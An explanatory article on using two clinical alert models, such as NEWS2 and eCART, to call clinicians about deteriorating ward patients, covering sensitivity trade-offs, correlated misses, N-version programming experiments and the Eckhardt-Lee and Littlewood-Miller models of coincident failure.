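# Two Alert Models for One Patient: What Redundancy Buys in Calling Clinicians, and When Both Models Fail Together

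## How two alert models share the task of calling a clinician

An alert model is a model or score that uses a hospital patient's data and calls a clinician when its output passes a threshold. Hospitals run alert models on general wards, where a clinician looks after many patients and may be slow to notice early signs of deterioration, a serious worsening of a patient's condition. Studies usually count deterioration as a transfer to intensive care or a death. A hospital with one alert model can run another on the same patients and let either call. The second model helps only with patients whom the first one misses, so its value depends on how often both miss the same patient.

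### From the bedside to the call

An invented patient, a woman of 71, is on her second day of treatment for pneumonia. At two in the afternoon a nurse takes her vital signs and types them into the electronic record: 22 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen, systolic blood pressure of 108, pulse of 104, temperature of 38.4 °C, fully alert.

One of the hospital's two alert models is the 2017 revision of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which adds up points for how far each vital sign lies from normal. On the chart in *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), published by Britain's Royal College of Physicians, the patient gets 2 points for her breathing and 1 each for saturation, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, for a total of 6. When the total is 5 or more, the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to inform the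 medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment and repeat the measurements at least every hour. At 7 points, the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) requires a team that includes staff with critical care skills.

In this example, the hospital's other model is a machine-learned score that runs from 0 to 100 and alerts at 93, like the American score eCART at its moderate-risk setting. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eCART on almost two million admissions. The hospital's model uses the same vital signs as NEWS2, along with her blood results and the trend over the past day, and gives her a score of 88. NEWS2 alerts but the machine-learned model does not, so the hospital needs a rule for what happens next.

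Calls work differently from hospital to hospital. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford Hospital. This model, made by the record-software company Epic Systems, uses 31 measures from the patient's record to produce a new score every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65 out of 100, the system messaged the patient's nurse and physician, who were to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, a program at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that pulls vital signs and laboratory results every hour, sorts patients into three risk groups and pages the physicians and the charge nurse about anyone at high risk. Other hospitals leave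 the call to a person. On the wards in *Clinical impact of implementing a rapid-response team*, an alert appeared on a screen at the nursing station, and the nurse called the rapid response team (clinicians who come to a ward patient in trouble) with one click.

Nurses on those wards took vital signs every six hours, and that interval matters more than how often a model recalculates. A model can recalculate every 15 minutes, but if nobody has measured the patient since 10 a.m., it is still using the 10 a.m. breathing rate. eCART, for example, carries the last recorded vital signs forward until new ones arrive.

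Clinicians also have to act on an alert. Mann, Good and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, divide a rapid response system into a recognition limb, which finds the patient, and a response limb, which attends to the patient. Their review of 46 publications found no reproducible link between deploying algorithms that predict deterioration and better outcomes for patients. The Stanford result is more encouraging. Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above the threshold of 65 with patients just below it, and estimated that the alert and the meeting together cut escalations (rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care, cardiopulmonary arrests) by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and deaths did not fall significantly. This is some evidence, though thin, that patients are worse off when the model misses them, and any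 argument for a second model depends on it.

### Counting the errors

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition of deterioration: death on a ward or direct transfer from a ward to intensive care, within 24 hours of a score. Across 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, 4.6% of patients died on a ward or were transferred from a ward to intensive care. The table below rounds that up to 5% and sorts 1,000 invented patients by outcome and by which of two models, A and B, alerted beforehand.

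| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models alerted | 19 | 40 | 59 |
| Only model A alerted | 11 | 60 | 71 |
| Only model B alerted | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Neither alerted | 14 | 810 | 824 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Model A alerted for 130 patients, of whom 30 deteriorated, so the other 100 alerts were false. It also had 20 misses, which are patients who deteriorated without an earlier alert from the model. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it alerted for, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerted patients who deteriorated, is 30 out of 130, or 23%. Model B has a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of 24%. The 14 deteriorating patients in the fourth row are joint misses, meaning that neither model alerted for them.

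These figures are fair to the models. In the Yale New Haven data, the Epic Deterioration Index, at one threshold, would have alerted for 10.5% of stays and caught 53.7% of the deteriorations, which is close to model B. Even a decent model's alerts are mostly false, because patients who will not deteriorate outnumber those who will by 19 to 1. The alert burden is the number of alerts that staff must answer, including false ones.

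Published values of these measures depend heavily on what a study counts. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which screens for organ dysfunction caused by infection. At the University of Michigan, counting each hospital stay once, they found a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 13%. When they instead counted every 15-minute prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the same model at the same threshold had a sensitivity of 25% and a positive predictive value of 2%. The invented table counts each patient once.

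### Two ways of joining the outputs

Under the either-model rule, the hospital calls a clinician if at least one model alerts. Under the both-models rule, it calls only if both do. Safety engineers call these arrangements one-out-of-two and two-out-of-two. The woman with pneumonia gets a clinician only under the either-model rule. The results for the 1,000 patients follow.

| Arrangement | Caught | Missed | False alerts | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
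|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 30 | 20 | 100 | 60% | 23% |
| Model B alone | 25 | 25 | 80 | 50% | 24% |
| Either-model rule | 36 | 14 | 140 | 72% | 20% |
| Both-models rule | 19 | 31 | 40 | 38% | 32% |

Calling a clinician when either model alerts reduces misses but increases false alerts. Requiring both models to alert reduces false alerts, but it misses more patients than using either model alone.

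Suppose a hospital already uses model A and is considering adding model B under the either-model rule. Adding model B would identify 6 more deteriorating patients and produce 40 more false alerts. Only 13% of the added alerts would be true, compared with 24% of all model B's alerts, because model A already identifies most of the deteriorating patients that model B does. Model B's own positive predictive value is therefore the wrong figure for deciding whether to add it to model A.

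A hospital can make much the same trade between sensitivity and false alerts with one model, by moving its threshold. When Churpek and colleagues raised eCART's threshold from 93 to 97, positive predictive value rose from 9.0% to 14.2% and sensitivity fell from 51.8% to 38.6% (they counted every score, which keeps the values low). A second model should therefore add fewer false alerts than lowering the first model's threshold would for the same gain in sensitivity.

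Choosing the threshold is as much a decision about workload as about medicine. Clinicians in Toronto told the CHARTwatch team that they could accept two false alerts for each true one. The team chose a slightly stricter threshold, which aimed for a positive predictive value of 40%. The actual value on the ward was 27%, or nearly three false alerts for each true one, even with transfers to palliative care and to a higher-acuity unit counted as true.

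### Two meanings of "independent"

People may call two alert models independent because each reaches its output without seeing the other's. This is separate decision, and it is a matter of wiring: the hospital can arrange it and check that it holds. Statistical independence is a different property. It means that one model's miss tells nothing about whether the other misses, and in that case the joint miss rate is the product of the two miss rates:

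P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses)

Model A misses 40% of deteriorating patients and model B misses 50%. If their misses were statistically independent, both models would miss 20% of the patients, or 10 out of 50, but in the table both miss 14. Model B is more likely to miss a patient if model A does. It misses 14 of the 20 patients whom model A misses (70%), but only 11 of the 30 whom model A catches (37%).

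The two sensitivities don't determine how many patients both models miss. With sensitivities of 60% and 50%, that number could be anywhere from 0, where the pair catches everyone, to 20, where model B catches no one that model A missed. Finding it requires comparing both models' results on the same patients and counting the joint misses.

The two models' errors can be correlated even though each model decides without seeing the other's output. If the nurse, in a hurry, enters 18 breaths a minute for a patient who is taking 26, both models receive 18, and both may stay below threshold for that reason. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, lists redundancy as a guard against random mistakes, chiefly those of hardware. Errors caused by the same wrong input are not random in this sense, unlike the failures of two pumps that wear out at unrelated times.

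### The kinds of model in use

Point scores are the older kind of alert model. A group of experts decides which vital signs count and how many points each abnormal range gets, and a nurse can add up the points on paper. NEWS2 is the standard for adult patients across NHS England. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. It also produces many false positives. The nurses with the one-click screen used the Modified Early Warning Score, which is also a point score.

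Developers of machine-learned scores instead fit a formula to the records of past patients. The formula can be fairly simple, as in the Epic Deterioration Index, a form of logistic regression that weights each input and converts the weighted sum into a risk. eCART, now in its fifth version, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Its developers trained it on 901,491 admissions and gave it 97 inputs, including trends.

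Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from 2018, was a logistic regression. Version 2, from 2022, is a tree model that Epic allows hospitals to tune on their own past patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still had version 1. The four health systems in the study needed thresholds from 14 to 37 to reach a sensitivity of 60%, so a threshold does not carry over from one hospital to the next. All four also kept version 1 running silently after version 2 took over the alerts. During the study, both versions scored the same patients and made separate decisions, but only version 2 could call a clinician.

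Two alert models can use different mathematics and still rely on the same information. eCART's four most important inputs are the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours, the amount of oxygen the patient is receiving, the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, and the heart rate. NEWS2 assigns points for all four measurements. A hospital that used both would have one hand-made score and one learned from data, but both would depend heavily on the same few readings taken by the same nurse.

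### What the disagreement is about

Many engineers would say that a second model is worth having, because every alert model misses some patients and even a moderately accurate addition will find a few of them. They would also say that a hospital must never assume the two models are independent, since the gain it calculates by multiplying their miss rates may not exist. These views are harder to reconcile with the concern that the extra alarms may do more harm than good. Edelson and colleagues warn that staff are likely to ignore a tool with many false alarms or, worse, that it will draw nurses and critical care beds away from patients who need them more.

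These views differ on how often both models miss the same patient, what causes those joint misses, whether a hospital can choose or build two models that fail on different patients, and whether ward staff can answer the alerts that the either-model rule adds.

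## The case for a second model

People who favour a second alert model argue that no single failure should leave a patient unattended. If a hospital has only one model, a score just below the threshold, an overnight server crash or a faulty software update can prevent a call about a sick patient. A second model running on the same patients may still call. Supporters add that a missed call is worse than a needless one, because a deteriorating patient whom nobody visits may die, while a needless visit takes some of a clinician's time.

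The case for a second model comes from safety engineering. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), defines redundancy as having several backup components for each critical function, so that one failure is not enough to cause an accident. His examples are a handbrake that can slow a car when the foot brake works badly, copies of important documents on several hard drives, and opinions from several doctors in case one gets a diagnosis wrong. The doctors are the closest match to alert models, because a competent doctor can still be wrong about a patient.

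A recent trial gives stronger evidence that alerts can help patients than the Stanford result does. According to NEJM Journal Watch, investigators randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use a machine-learned score based on nurses' real-time documentation. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. The trial would support adding a second model only if the comparison units were already running one.

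### The 90% rule of thumb

Hendrycks also writes that in many cases it seems reasonable to assume that another layer of defence eliminates about 90% of the remaining risk. He is describing the Swiss cheese model, in which each defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens only where the holes in every slice line up.

For two alert models under the either-model rule, the risk still present is the set of patients whom model A misses. Model B removes the share of them that it catches:

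share of remaining risk removed = P(B alerts, given that A misses)

If the two models' misses are statistically independent, the share of model A's misses that model B catches equals model B's sensitivity. To remove 90% of the remaining risk, model B must therefore catch 90% of all deteriorating patients or be unusually good at catching the ones model A misses. Sensitivity that high is hard to reach. The Yale New Haven comparison by Edelson and colleagues tested six scores at two thresholds each, and the highest sensitivity, counting each hospital stay once, was 84%.

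Hendrycks assumes the 90% figure rather than measuring it. His examples also combine different kinds of safeguards, such as training an AI system to refuse harmful requests and then monitoring it after release, whereas two alert models do the same job. He adds that safety engineers now largely regard the Swiss cheese model and similar methods as too simple for complex systems. His definition of redundancy still applies, but a hospital can't use the 90% figure to estimate what a second model would catch.

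### A worked count from Yale New Haven

A better estimate starts from how many patients real models miss. Edelson and colleagues ran their six scores on the same 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses between March 2019 and November 2023. Three were commercial scores (eCART, the Epic Deterioration Index and the Rothman Index), and three were point scores (the Modified Early Warning Score, NEWS2 and its predecessor NEWS). The patient deteriorated in 16,693 of the stays.

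To compare the scores fairly, the team matched their thresholds by specificity, the share of readings that correctly stay below the threshold. The high-risk threshold for NEWS was 7 points, and for every other score they chose the threshold with the closest specificity. The eCART threshold was 97. A deterioration counted as caught if the score had reached its threshold at any time earlier in the stay. eCART caught 12,711 deteriorations (76.1%), and NEWS caught 11,238 (67.3%).

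By subtraction, eCART missed 3,982 patients and NEWS missed 5,455. The article's tables report each score's catches separately, so they don't show how many patients both scores missed. The figures below are calculated from the published counts under four assumptions about the overlap.

| Share of eCART's misses that NEWS also misses | Joint misses | Share of all deteriorations | Patients NEWS adds to eCART |
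|---|---|---|---|
| 32.7% (statistical independence) | 1,301 | 7.8% | 2,681 |
| 50% | 1,991 | 11.9% | 1,991 |
| 70% | 2,787 | 16.7% | 1,195 |
| 100% | 3,982 | 23.9% | 0 |

The first row multiplies the two miss rates, 23.9% and 32.7%. If the misses were independent, running both scores would cut missed deteriorations by two-thirds. In the last row, NEWS misses every patient that eCART misses, so it adds nothing. Joint misses could in principle fall below 1,301, but that would be surprising because both scores rely so heavily on the same vital signs.

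Supporters have some reason to expect a result above the last row. Two of eCART's most important inputs, the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, appear in none of the other five scores. NEWS assigns points to the current readings, so the two scores can rank the same patient differently even when a nurse has entered only one set of vital signs.

Adding NEWS should also be compared with lowering eCART's own threshold. At a threshold of 94, eCART caught 13,989 deteriorations, 1,278 more than at 97. To match that gain, NEWS would have to catch about a third of the deteriorations eCART missed at 97, and with an overlap of 70% it would fall slightly short. Lowering the threshold raised the number of stays with an alert by 27,079, from 46,682 to 73,761, and adding NEWS would have to raise it by less.

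Edelson and colleagues calculated eCART and NEWS retrospectively from stored records, and a live score can fail in ways that this doesn't show. They also disclose a patent on eCART held by Edelson and Churpek, with royalties, and Edelson's equity in AgileMD, the company behind it. If eCART does worse in daily use than in this study, a second model would have more missed patients to catch.

### Why a second model cannot lose an alert

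Supporters don't need statistical independence to show that a second model does no harm to the count of patients flagged. Under the either-model rule, the hospital still flags every patient whom model A would have flagged alone. For the misses, this means:

P(A and B both miss) ≤ the smaller of P(A misses) and P(B misses)

Correlation between the models can reduce the gain from a second model to zero, but not below it. In the Yale New Haven data, eCART alone misses 3,982 patients, and adding NEWS can't increase that number.

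Adding a more sensitive model to an existing one is certain to catch more deteriorations. At its high-risk threshold, the Epic Deterioration Index caught 8,967 deteriorations, 3,744 fewer than eCART. A hospital that used the Epic index and added eCART would have caught at least 3,744 more, however much the two models' misses overlapped. Replacing the Epic index with eCART would also have caught 3,744 more, so only the gain beyond that number is a reason to run both models.

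The guarantee holds only if the hospital leaves model A's threshold unchanged. If a manager raises it to make room for model B's alerts, model A will miss some cases it would have caught, and model B may not catch them.

The argument also requires staff to respond as they did with one model, because the inequality covers alerts, not visits. Hendrycks gives the example of a normally diligent operator who may become less careful, believing that technology has taken over part of the job. Similarly, a nurse who knows that two models are monitoring a patient may look in less often. The extra false alerts could also slow the response to true ones.

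Some joint misses will do no harm, because a nurse may notice that a patient looks grey and call a doctor even if neither model alerts. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the deterioration identified by the scores clinicians had already noticed. The same uncertainty applies to the second model's catches, since some will be patients whom a doctor is already treating.

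### How early the call comes

Under the either-model rule, the call goes out at the earlier of the two alerts, so adding a second model can make a call earlier but not later. If eCART alerts two hours before a patient deteriorates and NEWS alerts nine hours before, adding NEWS to eCART moves the call seven hours earlier. The number of patients caught stays the same, because eCART alone would have caught this one.

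Edelson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. At the high-risk thresholds, the median time from the first alert to deterioration was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS, 1 hour for the Epic Deterioration Index and zero for the Rothman Index.

For both eCART and NEWS, at least a quarter of deteriorations had a recorded lead time of zero. Most of these were deteriorations that the score missed, which the team recorded as zero hours, rather than ones where the alert came too late. eCART missed 23.9% of deteriorations and NEWS missed 32.7%. Among the patients whom eCART did catch, about two-thirds had at least 11 hours' warning (calculated from the median and the number of catches).

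The longest lead times deserve more suspicion. In a quarter of deteriorations, eCART's first alert came at least 69 hours beforehand. A patient who passes the threshold on Monday, recovers, and deteriorates on Thursday from a new blood clot counts as a catch, although Monday's alert gave no warning of the clot. The study also drew readings at random from the 24 hours before a deterioration. eCART had reached 97 in only 42.5% of them, and NEWS had reached 7 in 31.5%. Therefore, probably more patients went without a useful warning than the 3,982 whom eCART missed outright. That means a second model could help more patients, but also that some of NEWS's 11,238 catches came too early to help.

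### Cover during outages and updates

A second model can also take over while the first is down. This benefit doesn't depend on how much the models' misses overlap. Suppose the last row of the table is correct and NEWS catches no patient whom eCART misses. NEWS then catches no additional patients while both models are running. But if eCART is down for a day, NEWS still catches about two-thirds of the deteriorating patients, when the hospital would otherwise have no alerts.

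A second model's value as a backup depends on whether both models go down at the same time. If each is out of service for a hypothetical 1% of the year, and the outages are unrelated, both are out together for a little under an hour a year. If every outage starts in the electronic record that feeds both models, the hospital goes without alerts for about 88 hours. A hospital that wants a backup therefore needs to run the models on separate servers, update them on different days and check what each one depends on. A point score has an advantage because a nurse can add it up on paper when the computers are down.

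The backup must also be ready for use. The four health systems that tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model kept version 1 running silently, and a hospital could turn such a model's alerts back on during an outage. The hospital would first have to check that the model's old threshold still suited its patients and that ward staff knew how to respond to the alerts.

Staff also have to notice the outage, which can be hard because a working alert model produces no alerts for most patients most of the time. At the threshold of 97, eCART would have alerted for about 27 patients a day across the seven campuses (calculated), so a whole day without an alert would point to a fault. The smallest campus admitted only about six of the study's patients a day and, at the average alert rate, would have had fewer than one alert a day, so a day without alerts there would be weak evidence of a fault. If NEWS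 kept alerting as usual while eCART produced no alerts for a week, staff would have a reason to check eCART.

### Disagreement as a signal

When one model alerts for a patient and the other doesn't, the hospital knows right away that one of them is wrong. With a single model, it would have to wait for the patient's outcome to discover an error.

In the invented table of 1,000 patients, models A and B disagreed about 117, of whom 17 (15%) deteriorated. The rate was 32% when both models alerted and under 2% when neither did. Disagreement therefore identifies a group at intermediate risk, but it doesn't show which model was wrong. The model that alerted was wrong for 100 of the 117 patients, because most alerts are false, but anyone who dismissed all 117 alerts for that reason would miss the 17 patients who deteriorated, and catching such patients is the reason to have a second model.

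The woman with pneumonia had a NEWS2 score that passed the threshold and a machine-learned score that stayed below it. A clinician who knew the models disagreed could count her breaths again or order a new blood test. The either-model rule alone doesn't show this disagreement, because it sends the same call whether one model alerted or both did. To benefit from disagreement, the hospital must keep both outputs and tell the clinician which model alerted.

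Research on other kinds of model suggests that disagreement between models can be a useful warning. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, ran a group of models alongside a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain, without access to the product's inner workings. On 2,919 scans, they used the added models to grade how much confidence a radiologist should place in each of the product's results, and they suggested different actions for different grades.

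A second model may be most valuable when the first is wrong but highly confident. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) addresses this problem in language models. A language model's own confidence can't reveal such errors, so the paper proposes having a second model evaluate the answer and flag disagreement. On a ward, the equivalent would be a deteriorating patient whom eCART scores at 40, far below the threshold, while NEWS stands at 8. The paper's experiments are on language models, so they support using a second alert model only by analogy.

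A hospital can also track the rate of disagreement over time to find out whether a model has become less accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed such a method in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train a model that can produce many slightly different versions of itself. Using data from a period when the model works well, they draw a sample of patients, compare each version's predictions with the main model's, and record the highest rate of disagreement. They repeat this many times to find the normal range. Once the model is in use, they make the same calculation on new patients and raise a warning if the result is higher than nearly all the normal values.

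Nguyen and colleagues' method doesn't require patient outcomes, which is useful when a prediction concerns the next two weeks. One of their tests used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. They report few false warnings when the patients changed but the model remained accurate, and a detection rate comparable to other methods when accuracy fell. Their versions all come from one model, so the results don't carry over directly to two models with different designs. A hospital could still follow the same steps with models A and B. If they normally disagree about 12% of patients and the figure rises to 20%, something has changed in the patients, the data or one of the models.

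A second model helps only if it differs from the first. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, describes running identical AI components side by side and accepting a result only if they agree, with the option of having a person review the rest. It cites the two chips in Tesla's Autopilot computer as an example. Identical components that receive the same data will normally return the same answer, even when it is wrong, so a disagreement is more likely to reveal a broken chip than a bad prediction. On a ward, waiting for agreement would also amount to the both-models rule, unless someone reviewed the disagreements quickly enough to help the patient.

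Comparing two models doesn't reveal a mistake they both make, even if the models are quite different. In the invented table, 14 patients deteriorated without an alert from either model. Because the models agreed about them, those 14 are among the 824 patients a clinician would have the least reason to check.

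## The case against assuming independence

A hospital that knows only the sensitivities of its two models may multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss, which assumes that the misses are statistically independent. Critics accept that a second model can help, but object to inferring independence from the fact that the models make separate decisions. The best-known evidence comes from software engineering in the 1980s, when researchers tested the same assumption on separately written programs.

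### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming guards against software faults. Several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority's answer. The method dates from the 1970s, but its cost long limited it to safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap. The method's promised reliability depends on separately written versions failing independently.

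Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests wouldn't filter the same faults out of every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 results for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure.

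The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed about 700 times in a million, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1%. Based on the failure counts, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 127 times if failures were independent. This happened 1,255 times. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of those inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and eight on two. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

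The counts for single pairs are closer to the case of two alert models. Each pair below combines a Virginia version with an Irvine version, and the expected figures come from multiplying the two versions' failure rates.

| Pair of versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected under independence | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
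| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Students working separately under the same rules wrote versions of the same program. Version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on, although the students who wrote them studied on opposite sides of the country. If version 8 were a hospital's first alert model, adding version 20 would catch no patient that version 8 missed. Versions 6 and 22, however, failed together about as often as chance predicts. Knowing that two versions were written separately was therefore not enough to predict how much their failures would overlap.

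Some of the overlap came from students making the same mistake. The program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case, which caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. The students also gave very similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

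### Objections to the experiment

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the results. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the experiment had measured the quality of a casual classroom exercise, and that a disciplined process with more testing would have removed most of the faults before the million inputs were run.

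Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they allowed that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. They added that nobody had shown experimentally that a stricter process reduces joint failures. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience still wrote a version with failures that correlated with those in the version by a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

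The critics also had their own study, in which programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that independence is a property of failures, so counting identical faults doesn't test it. In their experiment, many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and sometimes lay in quite different parts of the programs. Two alert models can likewise miss the same patient for different reasons, so a hospital can't work out the overlap in their misses by comparing their designs.

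A later NASA experiment supports Knight and Leveson. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues used 20 programs from a project at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the failures again were not independent. The NASA group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

The critics had a stronger point about scale. The programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson themselves wrote that they didn't know whether the result would extend to other applications. The experiment shows that separate work doesn't guarantee statistical independence, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how strongly its own models depend on each other. Versions 8 and 20 failed together a thousand times as often as independence predicts, which was possible only because each failed so rarely. Alert models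 are unlikely to exceed the prediction by that factor. If two models each miss 17% of patients, they can jointly miss at most 17%, about six times the 2.9% that independence predicts.

### Why hard cases break the multiplication

Two models whose developers never communicate will still not fail independently if some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for programs and their inputs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and their result applies equally well to alert models and patients.

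Imagine all the developers who might have built an alert model for a hospital. For a deteriorating patient x, let t(x) be the proportion of their models that would miss x. A textbook case of sepsis might have a t of 0.05, and a patient whose vital signs stay normal until the last hour might have a t of 0.9. If the hospital picks two developers independently at random, the probability that both of their models miss x is t(x)².

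Averaging over all deteriorating patients gives the two rates of interest:

P(one model misses) = mean of t(x)

P(both models miss) = mean of t(x)²

The variance of t, which measures how much difficulty differs from patient to patient, is by definition the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Rearranging that definition gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

P(both models miss) = (mean of t(x))² + variance of t(x)

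The first term is the hospital's estimate, the product of the two miss rates, and the second is the error in that estimate. A variance is never negative, so on average the estimate of joint misses is never too high. It is exact only if t is the same for every patient who occurs in practice, and otherwise it is too low.

Suppose 90% of deteriorating patients are ordinary and each model misses 10% of them. The other 10% are atypical, and each model misses 80% of those.

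| Patients | Share | Each model misses | Both miss | Contribution to joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.9 points |
| Atypical | 10% | 80% | 64% | 6.4 points |
| All | 100% | 17% | 7.3% | 7.3 points |

Each model misses 17% of patients overall. If their misses were independent, both models would miss 2.9% of patients (17% squared), but the true joint miss rate is 7.3%, about two and a half times as high. The 4.4-point difference is the variance of t. Among 1,000 deteriorating patients, a hospital that assumed independence would expect both models to miss 29, but they would miss 73, of whom 64 would be atypical.

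In this example, the two models' misses are independent among ordinary patients and among atypical patients. They become dependent when the hospital pools the two groups, because a patient whom model A misses is more likely to be atypical. Atypical patients make up 10% of all patients but 47% of those model A misses. They are also harder for model B to detect, so model B misses 43% of the patients model A misses, compared with 17% of all patients.

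For the same reason, adding models helps less than expected. A third model with the same miss rates would lower the joint miss rate from 7.3% to 5.2%, whereas multiplying the three models' overall miss rates gives 0.5%. Improving both models on ordinary patients also does little to lower the joint rate. If each missed only 5% of ordinary patients, its overall miss rate would fall by about a quarter, from 17% to 12.5%, but the joint rate would fall only from 7.3% to 6.6%. Tuning a model for overall sensitivity can easily improve it mostly on patients the other model already catches.

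The result is an average over possible pairs of developers, so a particular pair can do better or worse, as the pairs of programs did. The formula also requires t, which nobody can read from a patient's chart. Eckhardt and Lee had little evidence about how t varies in practice, so they explored invented distributions. The example above also uses an invented distribution, so its 7.3% is an illustration rather than an estimate for any real ward.

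### When the models find different patients hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both developers come from the same population, so a patient who is hard for one is equally hard for the other. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller removed that assumption by letting developers use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, where tA(x) is the proportion of models built by method A that would miss patient x, and tB(x) is the corresponding proportion for method B.

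The derivation runs as before. For a single patient, the probability that both models miss is tA(x) × tB(x). Averaging over patients gives:

P(both models miss) = mean of tA(x) × mean of tB(x) + covariance of tA and tB

The covariance is positive if patients who are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if patients who are hard for A tend to be easy for B. In the last case, the pair does better than it would if the two models failed independently.

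In this example, the miss rates are the same as before, 10% for a patient who is easy for a model and 80% for one who is hard, but each model has its own hard patients.

| Patients | Share | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Contribution to joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.8 points |
| Hard only for A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 8% | 0.8 points |
| Hard only for B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 8% | 0.8 points |
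| All | 100% | 17% | 17% | 2.4% | 2.4 points |

Each model still misses 17% of cases, so a hospital that looked only at sensitivity couldn't tell this pair from the previous one. But the joint miss rate is now 2.4%, which is a third of the previous pair's rate and about half a percentage point below the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent.

The joint rate is as low as the independent figure only when very few patients are hard for both models. Suppose 10% of patients are hard for each model. If one in ten of the patients who are hard for A is also hard for B, the joint rate is 2.9%, which is the independent figure. If five in ten are, it is 4.9%. A hospital that assumes independence is therefore assuming that a patient who is hard for one model is no more likely than anyone else to be hard for the other. That is a strong assumption, because both models rely on a nurse's latest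 readings.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case in this wider model. In the two examples, where each model has the same spread of difficulty, the joint rate can't exceed 7.3%, because the covariance is largest when exactly the same patients are hard for both models.

Littlewood and Miller showed that different methods can reduce joint failures, but not that any two methods will. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults behind the joint failures of the 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would probably do little to reduce such faults. The methods have to differ in which cases they are likely to fail on. Training the same kind of model in another programming language wouldn't change which cases those are.

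### A floor set by common causes

Two models can also fail together when no patient is unusually hard. A common cause is one fault or condition that makes both models fail at once, such as a lost network connection. Reliability engineers often represent common causes with the beta-factor model. It splits the failures of each component into a fraction β that hits both components together and a remainder, 1 − β, that hits each one separately. If each component fails with probability q, and failures are fairly rare, then:

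P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

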